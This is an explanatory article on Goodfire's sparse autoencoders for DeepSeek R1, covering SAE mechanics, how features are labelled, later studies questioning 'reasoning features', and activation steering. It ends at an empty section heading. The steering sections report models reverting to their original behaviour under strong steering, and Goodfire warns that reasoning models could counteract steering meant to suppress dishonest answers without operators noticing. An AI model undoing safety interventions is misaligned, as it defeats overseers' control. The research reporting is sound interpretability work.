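# Goodfire's open sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 and what they showed

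## What Goodfire released and how a sparse autoencoder works

The company Goodfire builds and sells tools for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. In April 2025 it released two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters that writes out long reasoning before it answers. An SAE is a small network that makes a larger network's internals easier to read. Goodfire's blog post, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, presented the two SAEs as early work and described a few features the company had found and some experiments in steering the model.

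### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers called the residual stream for each token. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its vector at that layer. In R1 the vector is 7,168 numbers long, according to the parameter count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

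Interpreting such a model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and so stores them as overlapping directions, each spread over many neurons. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which describes an earlier SAE, Goodfire acknowledged that this explanation is still largely an intuition with limited evidence outside toy models, though the success of SAEs lends it some support.

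### The autoencoder, step by step

If concepts are directions, and only a few of them matter at any one token, then it should be possible to describe each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. An SAE is a network trained to find such a dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every entry:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per entry, and each row works as a detector for one pattern. The two b terms are learned offsets. The function σ turns many of the strengths into zeros; the simplest choice, ReLU, does so by replacing every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation from the strengths that remain:

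x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form a dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. A feature (some papers say "latent") is one entry in the dictionary, a direction with a strength for each token. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, and the ratio between the two is the expansion factor.

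Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over a very large number of activations to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, and λ sets how heavily that sum is penalized. If λ were zero, the network could spread each activation over thousands of entries, which would be no easier to read than the neurons. When λ is too high, the network leaves out things that the model does represent.

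An invented example with two-number activations shows the trade-off. The dictionary holds three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), the offsets are zero, and the activation is x = (3, 4.2). Describing x as 3 of A plus 4.2 of B is exact, and the strengths add up to 7.2. Using C alone at strength 3 × 0.6 + 4.2 × 0.8 = 5.16 rebuilds x as (3.096, 4.128), with a squared error of 0.0144. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the total strength. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.72 for the exact description and 0.0144 + 0.516 = 0.5304 for the description using C, so the second is lower. At λ = 0.005, the losses are 0.036 and 0.0402, so the exact description has the lower loss. If the model represents, say, division along C, only the description using C is informative to a human reader.

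The example also shows a defect of the penalty, which pulls every strength towards zero. At λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest when C's strength is 5.11, not 5.16, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty by adopting a "top-k" rule. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With k = 1 and detectors that match the three directions, the encoder above would compute 3, 4.2 and 5.16 and keep only 5.16. Goodfire's SAE for R1's mathematics uses a top-k rule.

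### Putting a name to a feature

The features an SAE learns don't come with labels. To label one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records the tokens on which the feature is active, and looks for what the passages have in common. Language models now do most of this reading. For its Llama 3 SAE, Goodfire collected passages that activated each feature at different strengths, from weak to strong, and asked Claude what they shared. It then scored each label by testing whether the label was enough to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. A harder version of the test compared the feature with others that had similar labels.

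The labels vary widely. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, labels one feature of a small R1-derived model "mathematical formulas and equations" and another from the same dictionary "seemingly random punctuation within sentences expressing opinions or emotional states". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both labels, and neither has a score. The second reads as though the labelling model described the passages without finding a pattern they shared.

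A plausible label can still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method mainly gave credit for covering the cases where the feature fires and took little off for covering others. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, called the current way of assigning meanings "a little primitive" in the *Cognitive Revolution* episode *Mechanistic Interpretability*. He would also steer with a feature and trace where it leads in the network before settling on a name. He said an SAE can mislead in two ways. The dictionary may fail to capture what the model computes, or it may capture a real unit of computation that people then misname.

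### DeepSeek R1 and the models named after it

R1, released in January 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its layers contain many parallel subnetworks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, 37 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

R1 differs from ordinary chat models in its training. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and putting the reasoning between set markers. The reward did not constrain how the model reasoned. During training, the answers grew longer, the model began to check and revise its own work, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The output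 of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example conversations, more supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also published several smaller "distilled" models that carry R1's name. It made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, is a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled models also write long chains of thought, which they learned to do by imitation. Because they are still Qwen or Llama models internally, a feature found in one of them may have no counterpart in R1.

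DeepSeek hoped that researchers would use the distilled models to study how long reasoning works, and these models are more practical to study than R1 itself. R1's weights take up about 1,250 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so just holding them in memory requires sixteen 80-gigabyte graphics processors. Each token uses only a fraction of the weights, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may go to different experts. Training an SAE also requires activations for many tokens. One R1 activation from one layer is about 14 kilobytes, so activations for a billion tokens take up about 14 terabytes.

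Goodfire gave no such figures for R1 and mentioned only a custom inference engine. Its later *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. The compressed data filled about 33 terabytes. At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken about a year. Goodfire's modified server handled 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-processor machine, so ten machines could finish in six hours.

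### What is in the repository

Goodfire trained the first of the two R1 SAEs on the model's activations over a reasoning dataset that Goodfire had created, and the second on OpenR1-Math, a large public collection of mathematical reasoning. It also published its own dataset as r1-collect, which its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists with 27,300 rows and a date of 15 April 2025. Assuming around 5,000 tokens per row, which is a guess, the dataset contains about 140 million tokens. Goodfire wrote in 2026 that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking requires billions of tokens.

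Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also released databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, which anyone can browse on an ordinary computer. These passages are a narrower basis for labelling than the one Goodfire used for Llama 3, because a feature's strongest examples can look much tidier than its weak ones. According to the model card, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for the "logic" SAE, presumably the one for general reasoning, and replaced it on 17 April, so earlier downloads contain the wrong SAE.

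The repository name, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, indicates that the SAEs are at layer 37 of R1's 61 layers, about three-fifths of the way through. Goodfire chose a similar relative depth for its Llama models. The configuration file for the mathematics SAE lists an input width of 7,168, an expansion factor of 4 and k = 128, so its dictionary has 28,672 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token. Neither the post nor the model card gives these numbers for the general SAE. The highest feature number Goodfire quotes from the general SAE is 24,186, which is consistent with a dictionary of the same size.

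| | General reasoning SAE | Mathematics SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | r1-collect | OpenR1-Math |
| Layer | 37 | 37 |
| Dictionary size | not reported | 28,672 |
| Active features per token | not reported | at most 128 |
| Reconstruction error | not reported | not reported |

The missing reconstruction error matters most, because an SAE's output only approximates the model's activations, and without a measure of the gap nobody can say how much of R1's computation at layer 37 the features account for. The standard check is to replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Even a high score on this check needs careful interpretation. When Gao and colleagues tested an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means deleting the activations. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted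 text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A dictionary's size also doesn't show how much of it is in use. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the entries in an SAE can end up "dead", meaning never active on any text, if training takes no steps to prevent it. Goodfire did not report a count of dead features for R1. It had given somewhat more detail about its previous release. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) gave the number of active features per token, 121 for the 70B model and 91 for the 8B model, and described a test of how well the features worked for steering. Goodfire mentioned measuring reconstruction quality there too, but gave no figure.

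### Whether these were the first

Goodfire called the two SAEs the first public interpreter models, its general name for such tools, for a "true reasoning model", and the first for any model of this scale. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University had already released *Llama Scope R1*, a set of SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, in February 2025. Neuronpedia lists 32,768 features for one of them, more than in Goodfire's mathematics SAE, and OpenR1-Math was also part of the training data. By March, the research group EleutherAI had an SAE for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Both distilled models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which is what most people mean by a reasoning model. Goodfire's first claim therefore holds only if a "true" reasoning model must have learned to do this through its own reinforcement learning, not by copying R1.

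Goodfire's SAEs are the first known SAEs for the full R1, and both they and the model are free to download. A laboratory with enough hardware could therefore measure the missing reconstruction error itself. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4 in 2024, and GPT-4 may be larger than R1, but OpenAI never disclosed its size. OpenAI released a viewer for that SAE's features but not the SAE itself. It also released code and a set of SAEs for the far smaller GPT-2.

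## Features that seemed to track reasoning, and later tests of such features

### What Goodfire showed

Goodfire presented five features from its general reasoning SAE, numbered 15204, 24186, 18911, 17462 and 12281. It introduced them by saying that its SAEs had learned many features "which reconstruct behaviors core to reasoning models, such as backtracking". Backtracking means dropping a line of work partway through and trying another, which reasoning models often do on hard problems. Goodfire called the five features "curated" but did not explain how it chose them, how many similar features the SAE contains, or how reliably any of them tracks a behaviour.

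The post also has an interactive map of the general SAE's features, made with UMAP, which plots long vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to land close together. The map helps readers browse thousands of features, but a feature's position on it isn't evidence of what the feature does. A cluster of features that respond to the word "wait" could look just like a cluster that helps the model catch mistakes.

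Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, later made a stronger claim on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said the features from R1 were "qualitatively different" from those the company had seen in ordinary language models, and that they seemed to represent important units of the reasoning process. He made the remark in passing while discussing labelling. He also said that labels mostly tie a feature to a pattern in the text a model reads, whereas some features may reflect an internal process that isn't visible in the input or output.

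### From backtracking text to backtracking

A feature that is active in passages where R1 backtracks does not necessarily represent backtracking. To do so, it would have to carry information the rest of the model can use, roughly that the current approach has failed. But R1 tends to use the same few words when it backtracks, such as "wait" and "alternatively", so a feature that only detected "wait" would be active in the same passages. So would a feature that made the model more likely to write "wait" next, for whatever reason.

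Three invented sentences can help distinguish a feature that tracks backtracking from one that only detects the word "wait". "Wait, 7 is odd, so that can't work" contains both the word and backtracking. "We had to wait for the bus" contains only the word, and "Seven is odd, which rules this out, so back to the second equation" contains only backtracking. A backtracking feature should activate on the first and third sentences but not the second. If the passages in Goodfire's published databases come from reasoning text like the SAEs' training data, few of them will use "wait" without backtracking, so reading them alone can't rule out a word detector.

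### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, argued that an SAE can find real reasoning features. They studied the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. Their SAE has 65,536 features and sits at layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chat and half from R1's reasoning. It explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations with about 85 features active per token.

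To find candidates, they first compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and looked for words that R1 used much more often. After dropping words that are common in books generally, they settled on ten. They then gave each feature a "ReasonScore":

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's average strength in that part of the text, divided by the total for all features. "Near" covers two tokens before a word and three after it. H measures how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the ten words. A feature active around only one word has H = 0 and can't score above zero. A feature equally active around two words has H = 0.30, and its share near the words counts for 43% of its full value. The H term removes features that detect a single word, but a feature that responds to hesitant vocabulary in general would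 score very well.

Galichin and colleagues read the passages that activated each of the 200 features in the top 0.3%, checked which next words it promoted, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model by adding a feature's direction at twice its maximum observed strength. In a first run on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 8 lowered it by up to 4 points, and the other 29 made little difference. They tested the nine best more fully, along with feature 3942, which shortened the model's answers. The table gives some of the results, showing accuracy by majority vote over four answers, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

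| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and 20.5% longer reasoning, but those figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four more problems out of 30, and the model's reasoning there was slightly shorter than without steering. The MATH-500 gains are also probably too high, since the team had chosen nine of the ten features because they did well on that benchmark. Steering clearly changed how long the model reasoned, but the evidence that it improved the reasoning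 is weaker.

Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the features existed before the model learned to reason at length. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued training after switching to the distilled model, to reasoning text, or to both. At each stage they looked for features pointing in nearly the same direction as the 46 features. They found none at the start, none after changing only the model, and 4% after changing only the text. After both changes, they found 51% or 60%, depending on which change came first.

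Hardly any of the features appeared in the original Llama model, even though it was given reasoning text with the same "wait"s. This is better evidence than the steering results that the features aren't simple word detectors. They could still be features that prepare the model to write "wait", since only a model that habitually writes it would need them. Also, at least 40% of the features failed to appear even with both changes, so a feature's absence at an earlier stage doesn't prove much.

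### An attempt to break the interpretation

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to find counterexamples. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on ordinary text that contains phrases such as "therefore", and remains active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

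They also gave a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up words instead. Suppose the activation in a reasoning passage combines a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" with a part that reflects the reasoning itself and varies from passage to passage across many directions. In the simplest case, where the dictionary's directions are all at right angles, the sparsity penalty λ lowers every feature's strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than that to zero.

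With λ = 1, the SAE reduces a cue of strength 3 to 2.5. If the reasoning part also has a typical length of 3 but is spread over 100 directions, each direction has a typical strength of only 0.3, which is below the cut-off of 0.5. A theorem by Ma and colleagues implies that, on average, at most 12% of this part's squared length remains, and less than a millionth if it is spread over 1,000 directions. So the SAE keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning, although both contributed equally to the activation. The paper has a similar theorem for top-k SAEs, the type Goodfire used for mathematics. Ma and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation for their experiments, because it takes the dictionary as given, and a real SAE may learn directions that fit recurring combinations.

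The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. One of the six models was the distilled Llama model, tested with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. For each combination, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

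That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues counted any feature whose average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and they used the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. If only large effects (at least 0.8 standard deviations) count, the range across the 14 main combinations is 23% to 66%. For the distilled Llama model, 77% of the features responded on one dataset and 46% showed large effects. On the other dataset, the figures were 59% and 25%.

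Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on features that did not respond to inserted tokens. They took up to 20 of these features from each of the 14 main combinations, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples in up to ten rounds per feature. Gemini proposed an explanation of what a feature detected, wrote non-reasoning text with that pattern, and reworded the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it pushed the feature above half its maximum on real reasoning, and a reworded passage counted if the feature fell below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

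The test is very strict, so the result of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it sounds. Ten rounds of deliberate searching might produce counterexamples for most features in any SAE, including those whose meaning nobody disputes, and it would help to know how many of those undisputed features pass. The test is also applied to one feature at a time, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that a single feature may mix a verbal cue with part of the reasoning. For the distilled Llama model, they chose candidates by their own ranking rather than by ReasonScore, so the result does not directly test the 46 features above.

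Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, with its three top-ranked features. None of them improved accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 24 points. But the drop doesn't help establish what the features mean, because pushing a model's activations far in almost any direction can damage its answers.

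### Why a model writes "Wait"

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* examines the hesitation words by comparing the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Qwen model it came from. A transcoder adapter is a small sparse network that runs alongside part of each layer of the original model and learns to reproduce the changes made by later training, so its features describe only those changes. A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 of the about 229,000 features. It classified only 8.6% as related to reasoning behaviour and another 37% as related to technical content such as mathematics and code.

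In one example, the model had reached the correct answer, 70, to a problem from the 2025 AIME, and its most likely next word was "Wait". When the team traced which features contributed to that prediction, most of the contribution came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These depended partly on features active only on the prompt's formatting tokens. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and the team found no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty about it. Other cases looked similar. However, the method doesn't cover changes to the model's attention layers, so some checking could still happen there.

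The team then removed all 5,623 features of these two types. The frequency of the word "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and the average response shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Removing random features had much smaller effects. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy.

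Some learned features control how much a reasoning model hesitates and how long it reasons. In this model, much of the hesitation seems to be a habit of writing certain words, and removing most of it doesn't make the answers worse. A feature that only promotes those words would also be active around backtracking and would lengthen the chain of thought when amplified, so those two observations can't show that a feature represents the discovery of an error.

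### How much one dictionary can show

A more general doubt is whether an SAE's features correspond to anything the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the ReasonScore paper, tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the top-k type recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features. The 84.2% reported for the distilled Llama model is therefore weaker evidence of quality.

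The SAEs recovered few directions other than the most common ones. Backtracking is common in reasoning models' text, so features for it may be among the easier ones to find.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90, for example, on how well automatic labels fit the features. One restricted version had more freedom than "near random" suggests, because a direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6. Even so, the small gap means that a convincing label is weak evidence that the SAE has found a real unit of the model's computation.

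The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Top-k SAEs varied more than the older type with a sparsity penalty. Goodfire released one SAE for each dataset, so nobody knows whether feature 15204 would reappear if the company repeated the training.

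None of these studies tested Goodfire's SAEs or the full R1. Results from distilled models may not carry over, because a distilled model is trained to write "wait" wherever R1 wrote it, while R1's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. Goodfire's five features suggest that layer 37 of R1 has directions that are active when the model backtracks. A laboratory that can run R1 could check whether they respond to the word "wait" or to the behaviour. It would run ordinary sentences containing "wait" and backtracking reworded to avoid it through the model as far as layer 37, then apply the released encoder. Testing whether the features cause backtracking would require steering. Goodfire's two published steering examples use other features, one for division and one for answering quickly.

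## Two surprises in steering R1

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it writes. At a chosen layer, a program takes the activation x of each new token and adds a multiple of a feature's direction:

x′ = x + αv

The direction v is a column of the SAE's decoder matrix, and α is the strength. The later layers compute from x′ instead of x, while the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. Goodfire reported two effects in R1 that it had not seen in models without reasoning training. Steering failed if it began at the first token of the chain of thought. With some features, very strong steering brought back R1's original behaviour. Goodfire said it had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or why.

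### What usually happens as the strength rises

Goodfire's December 2024 post *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows the usual pattern in an ordinary chat model. The company asked Llama about the Andromeda galaxy while steering it with a feature for pirate speech.

| Strength | Llama's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | Full pirate style |
| 0.6 | Pirate style, with most facts right but the galaxy's size wrong |
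| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with quantities in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

Claude scored the answers for coherence and pirate style, and it still gave the answer at strength 1.4 a high mark, presumably because its instructions didn't cover accuracy. As the strength rises further, a model's output typically keeps returning to the feature's subject and then becomes incoherent.

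Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation for the sudden change at moderate strengths. If p is the probability of the target behaviour, then steering adds a fixed amount to its log-odds for each unit of strength:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα

Here b reflects how likely the behaviour is without steering, and a reflects how effective the direction is. Suppose a behaviour has a 1% probability without steering and a = 2. At strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its probability is 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. Most of the change happens between strengths 1 and 3, and an observer would notice little below 1. Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shaped curve in Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers, using directions computed from contrasting prompts instead of an SAE. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026)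 reports the same shape for the probability of words related to a target concept.

The useful range of steering strengths is narrow and depends on the prompt. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower feature and asked it who it was. At strength 8 the model claimed to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, the model clearly mentioned the tower at strength 11, and steering had no obvious effect at 8.

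### Steering too early

Goodfire normally steers a model from the first token of its response. This failed with R1, and steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

Goodfire's example of successful steering uses the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?" and feature 22286, which it labelled "Division". The program leaves the activations for the prompt and the opening unchanged, then adds the Division direction to the activation of each token R1 writes after that. If the steering swaps the operator, R1 should divide and answer 512 instead of 2,048. The post covers strengths from 0 to 10 and highlights the successful ones in green. It doesn't define the unit, so the numbers can't be compared with the strengths used for Llama.

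Arithmetic makes a good demonstration because we can easily see whether the operator has changed. But we can't tell from one problem how often the swap works. A feature that only promoted the words "divided by" could also lead R1 to 512.

Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt because phrases like it were so common in the reasoning traces it was trained on. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found that the active features differed strongly between the prompt (including the opening), the rest of the thinking, and the final answer. This is fairly weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the opening often restates the user's question, and similar text should activate similar features in any model.

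The position of R1's attention sinks is more informative. Goodfire calls a token an "attention sink" if its average activation strength is far higher than normal. It usually finds these tokens at the beginning of a model's response, but in R1 they appeared towards the end of the opening. Other researchers call the unusually large values "massive activations" and reserve "attention sink" for a token that receives a large share of the attention from later tokens. (Attention is the step in which one token's vector takes in information from earlier ones.) According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), a model's early layers write massive activations to create attention sinks.

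*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined attention in three of the distilled R1 models and found a sink in the usual place, on the marker that opens the text. This doesn't contradict Goodfire, because the paper summed attention over whole segments, so a further sink late in the opening would have been counted in the total for the reasoning and not shown separately.

Even if R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt, that doesn't fully explain why early steering fails. If steering starts at the first token and continues, as Goodfire usually does it, it also covers every token after the opening. Steering those later tokens alone works, so steering the opening must do some lasting damage. It might disturb the tokens with massive activations, which later tokens rely on. Or it might make R1 write an unfamiliar opening, of a kind it rarely had to continue in training. Goodfire didn't describe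 the failed outputs, and unchanged answers would suggest a different cause than gibberish would.

R1 seems to differ here from at least one other model family, Google's Gemma 2. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step mathematics. A constant strength often made them repeat a single word. Xie got better results by starting at a strength of 400 or 600 and reducing it to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, so nearly all the steering fell on the tokens where it fails in R1.

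A lab that can run R1 could test the hypothesis by replacing "Okay, so…" with an unusual opening of the same length, such as a remark about the weather, and steering only after it. If steering works just as well, it depends on the number of tokens that come first. If it works only after "Okay, so…", the familiar wording matters, as Goodfire supposes.

### Steering too hard

As Goodfire increased the steering strength of some features, R1 first showed the intended behaviour, then unexpectedly returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent.

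The published example uses the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and feature 15072, labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortens R1's thinking. Without steering, R1 answers that the meaning of life varies across perspectives, mentions philosophers, religions and science, and ends with the idea of finding fulfilment. The post again highlights the strengths at which steering worked. At higher strengths, according to Goodfire, R1 returns to its usual behaviour before its output breaks down.

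This example is harder to interpret than the arithmetic. R1 thinks at length by default, but a model confused by strong steering might also write at length, so the amount of text alone can't distinguish the two. Chance is another possible explanation, since Goodfire didn't report how many answers it sampled at each strength. If a feature produced the intended effect in 80% of answers throughout its useful range, a single sample at the top of that range would show the original behaviour one time in five.

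Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when its activations have become confused or incoherent, then stops and corrects itself. The company suggested that training for reasoning might encourage this, because frequent backtracking implies some internal sense of confusion.

Goodfire warned that, if the effect is general, steering reasoning models, for example to suppress dishonest answers, may need more sophisticated techniques because the models could counteract the change. In Louapre's results, the right strength varied from prompt to prompt, so a fixed setting will sometimes be too strong. Oversteering makes an ordinary model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. A model that reverted to its original behaviour would give a fluent answer, and an operator might not realize that the safety measure had stopped working.

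### Recovery in a model without reasoning training

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in five Llama and Gemma models, none trained for reasoning. Murat Cubuktepe is an author of both this paper and Goodfire's R1 post. The researchers asked the models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with an unrelated feature, strongly enough to reduce the average score of a first attempt to 30 out of 100. They looked for answers in which the model started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", while the steering was still on.

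In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation that still included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics. Claude, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of the steered answers, its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models recovered this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers. A model without reasoning training can therefore recover from steering, though rarely.

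Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect anything unusual in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered answers that had gone off topic and had Llama continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. Continued steering also made restarts less successful, with about half of the steered corrections succeeding, compared with about 95% of the unsteered ones.

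It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. For 447 episodes, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale. Text written with no helpful context scored 8.7. Text that followed an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, of the same length as the model's own correction, scored 30.4. The text that Llama wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Selection may also play a part. If the 447 episodes were all successful recoveries, as the paper's definition implies, then the researchers had picked Llama's own text partly because it was good.

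Some evidence suggests an internal contribution. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

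They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that practice at backtracking makes a model better at detecting when it is confused. However, R1's reward for correct answers could favour corrections that work.

For R1, these results suggest a simpler explanation than awareness of its internal state. R1 writes a long chain of thought, so it has many chances to detect errors in its own text. In the arithmetic problem, the text could show that it was dividing although the user had asked for multiplication. This explanation fits "Answer Quickly" less well, because a short chain of thought contains no obvious error. R1's reasoning at the steering strengths where its original behaviour returned would help to test the explanation. Reading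 its own text could be the cause if R1 first showed the steered behaviour and then corrected it, but not if the steered behaviour never appeared.

The study isn't a replication of Goodfire's finding. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts within an answer, whereas Goodfire compared whole answers at different steering strengths and didn't say whether R1 explicitly corrected itself. Llama recovered most often at intermediate strengths, and its text became repetitive at higher ones. Goodfire similarly reports that R1 returned to its original behaviour at strengths just below those that made it incoherent. But even at the best setting, Llama usually failed to recover.

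### Explanations without self-monitoring

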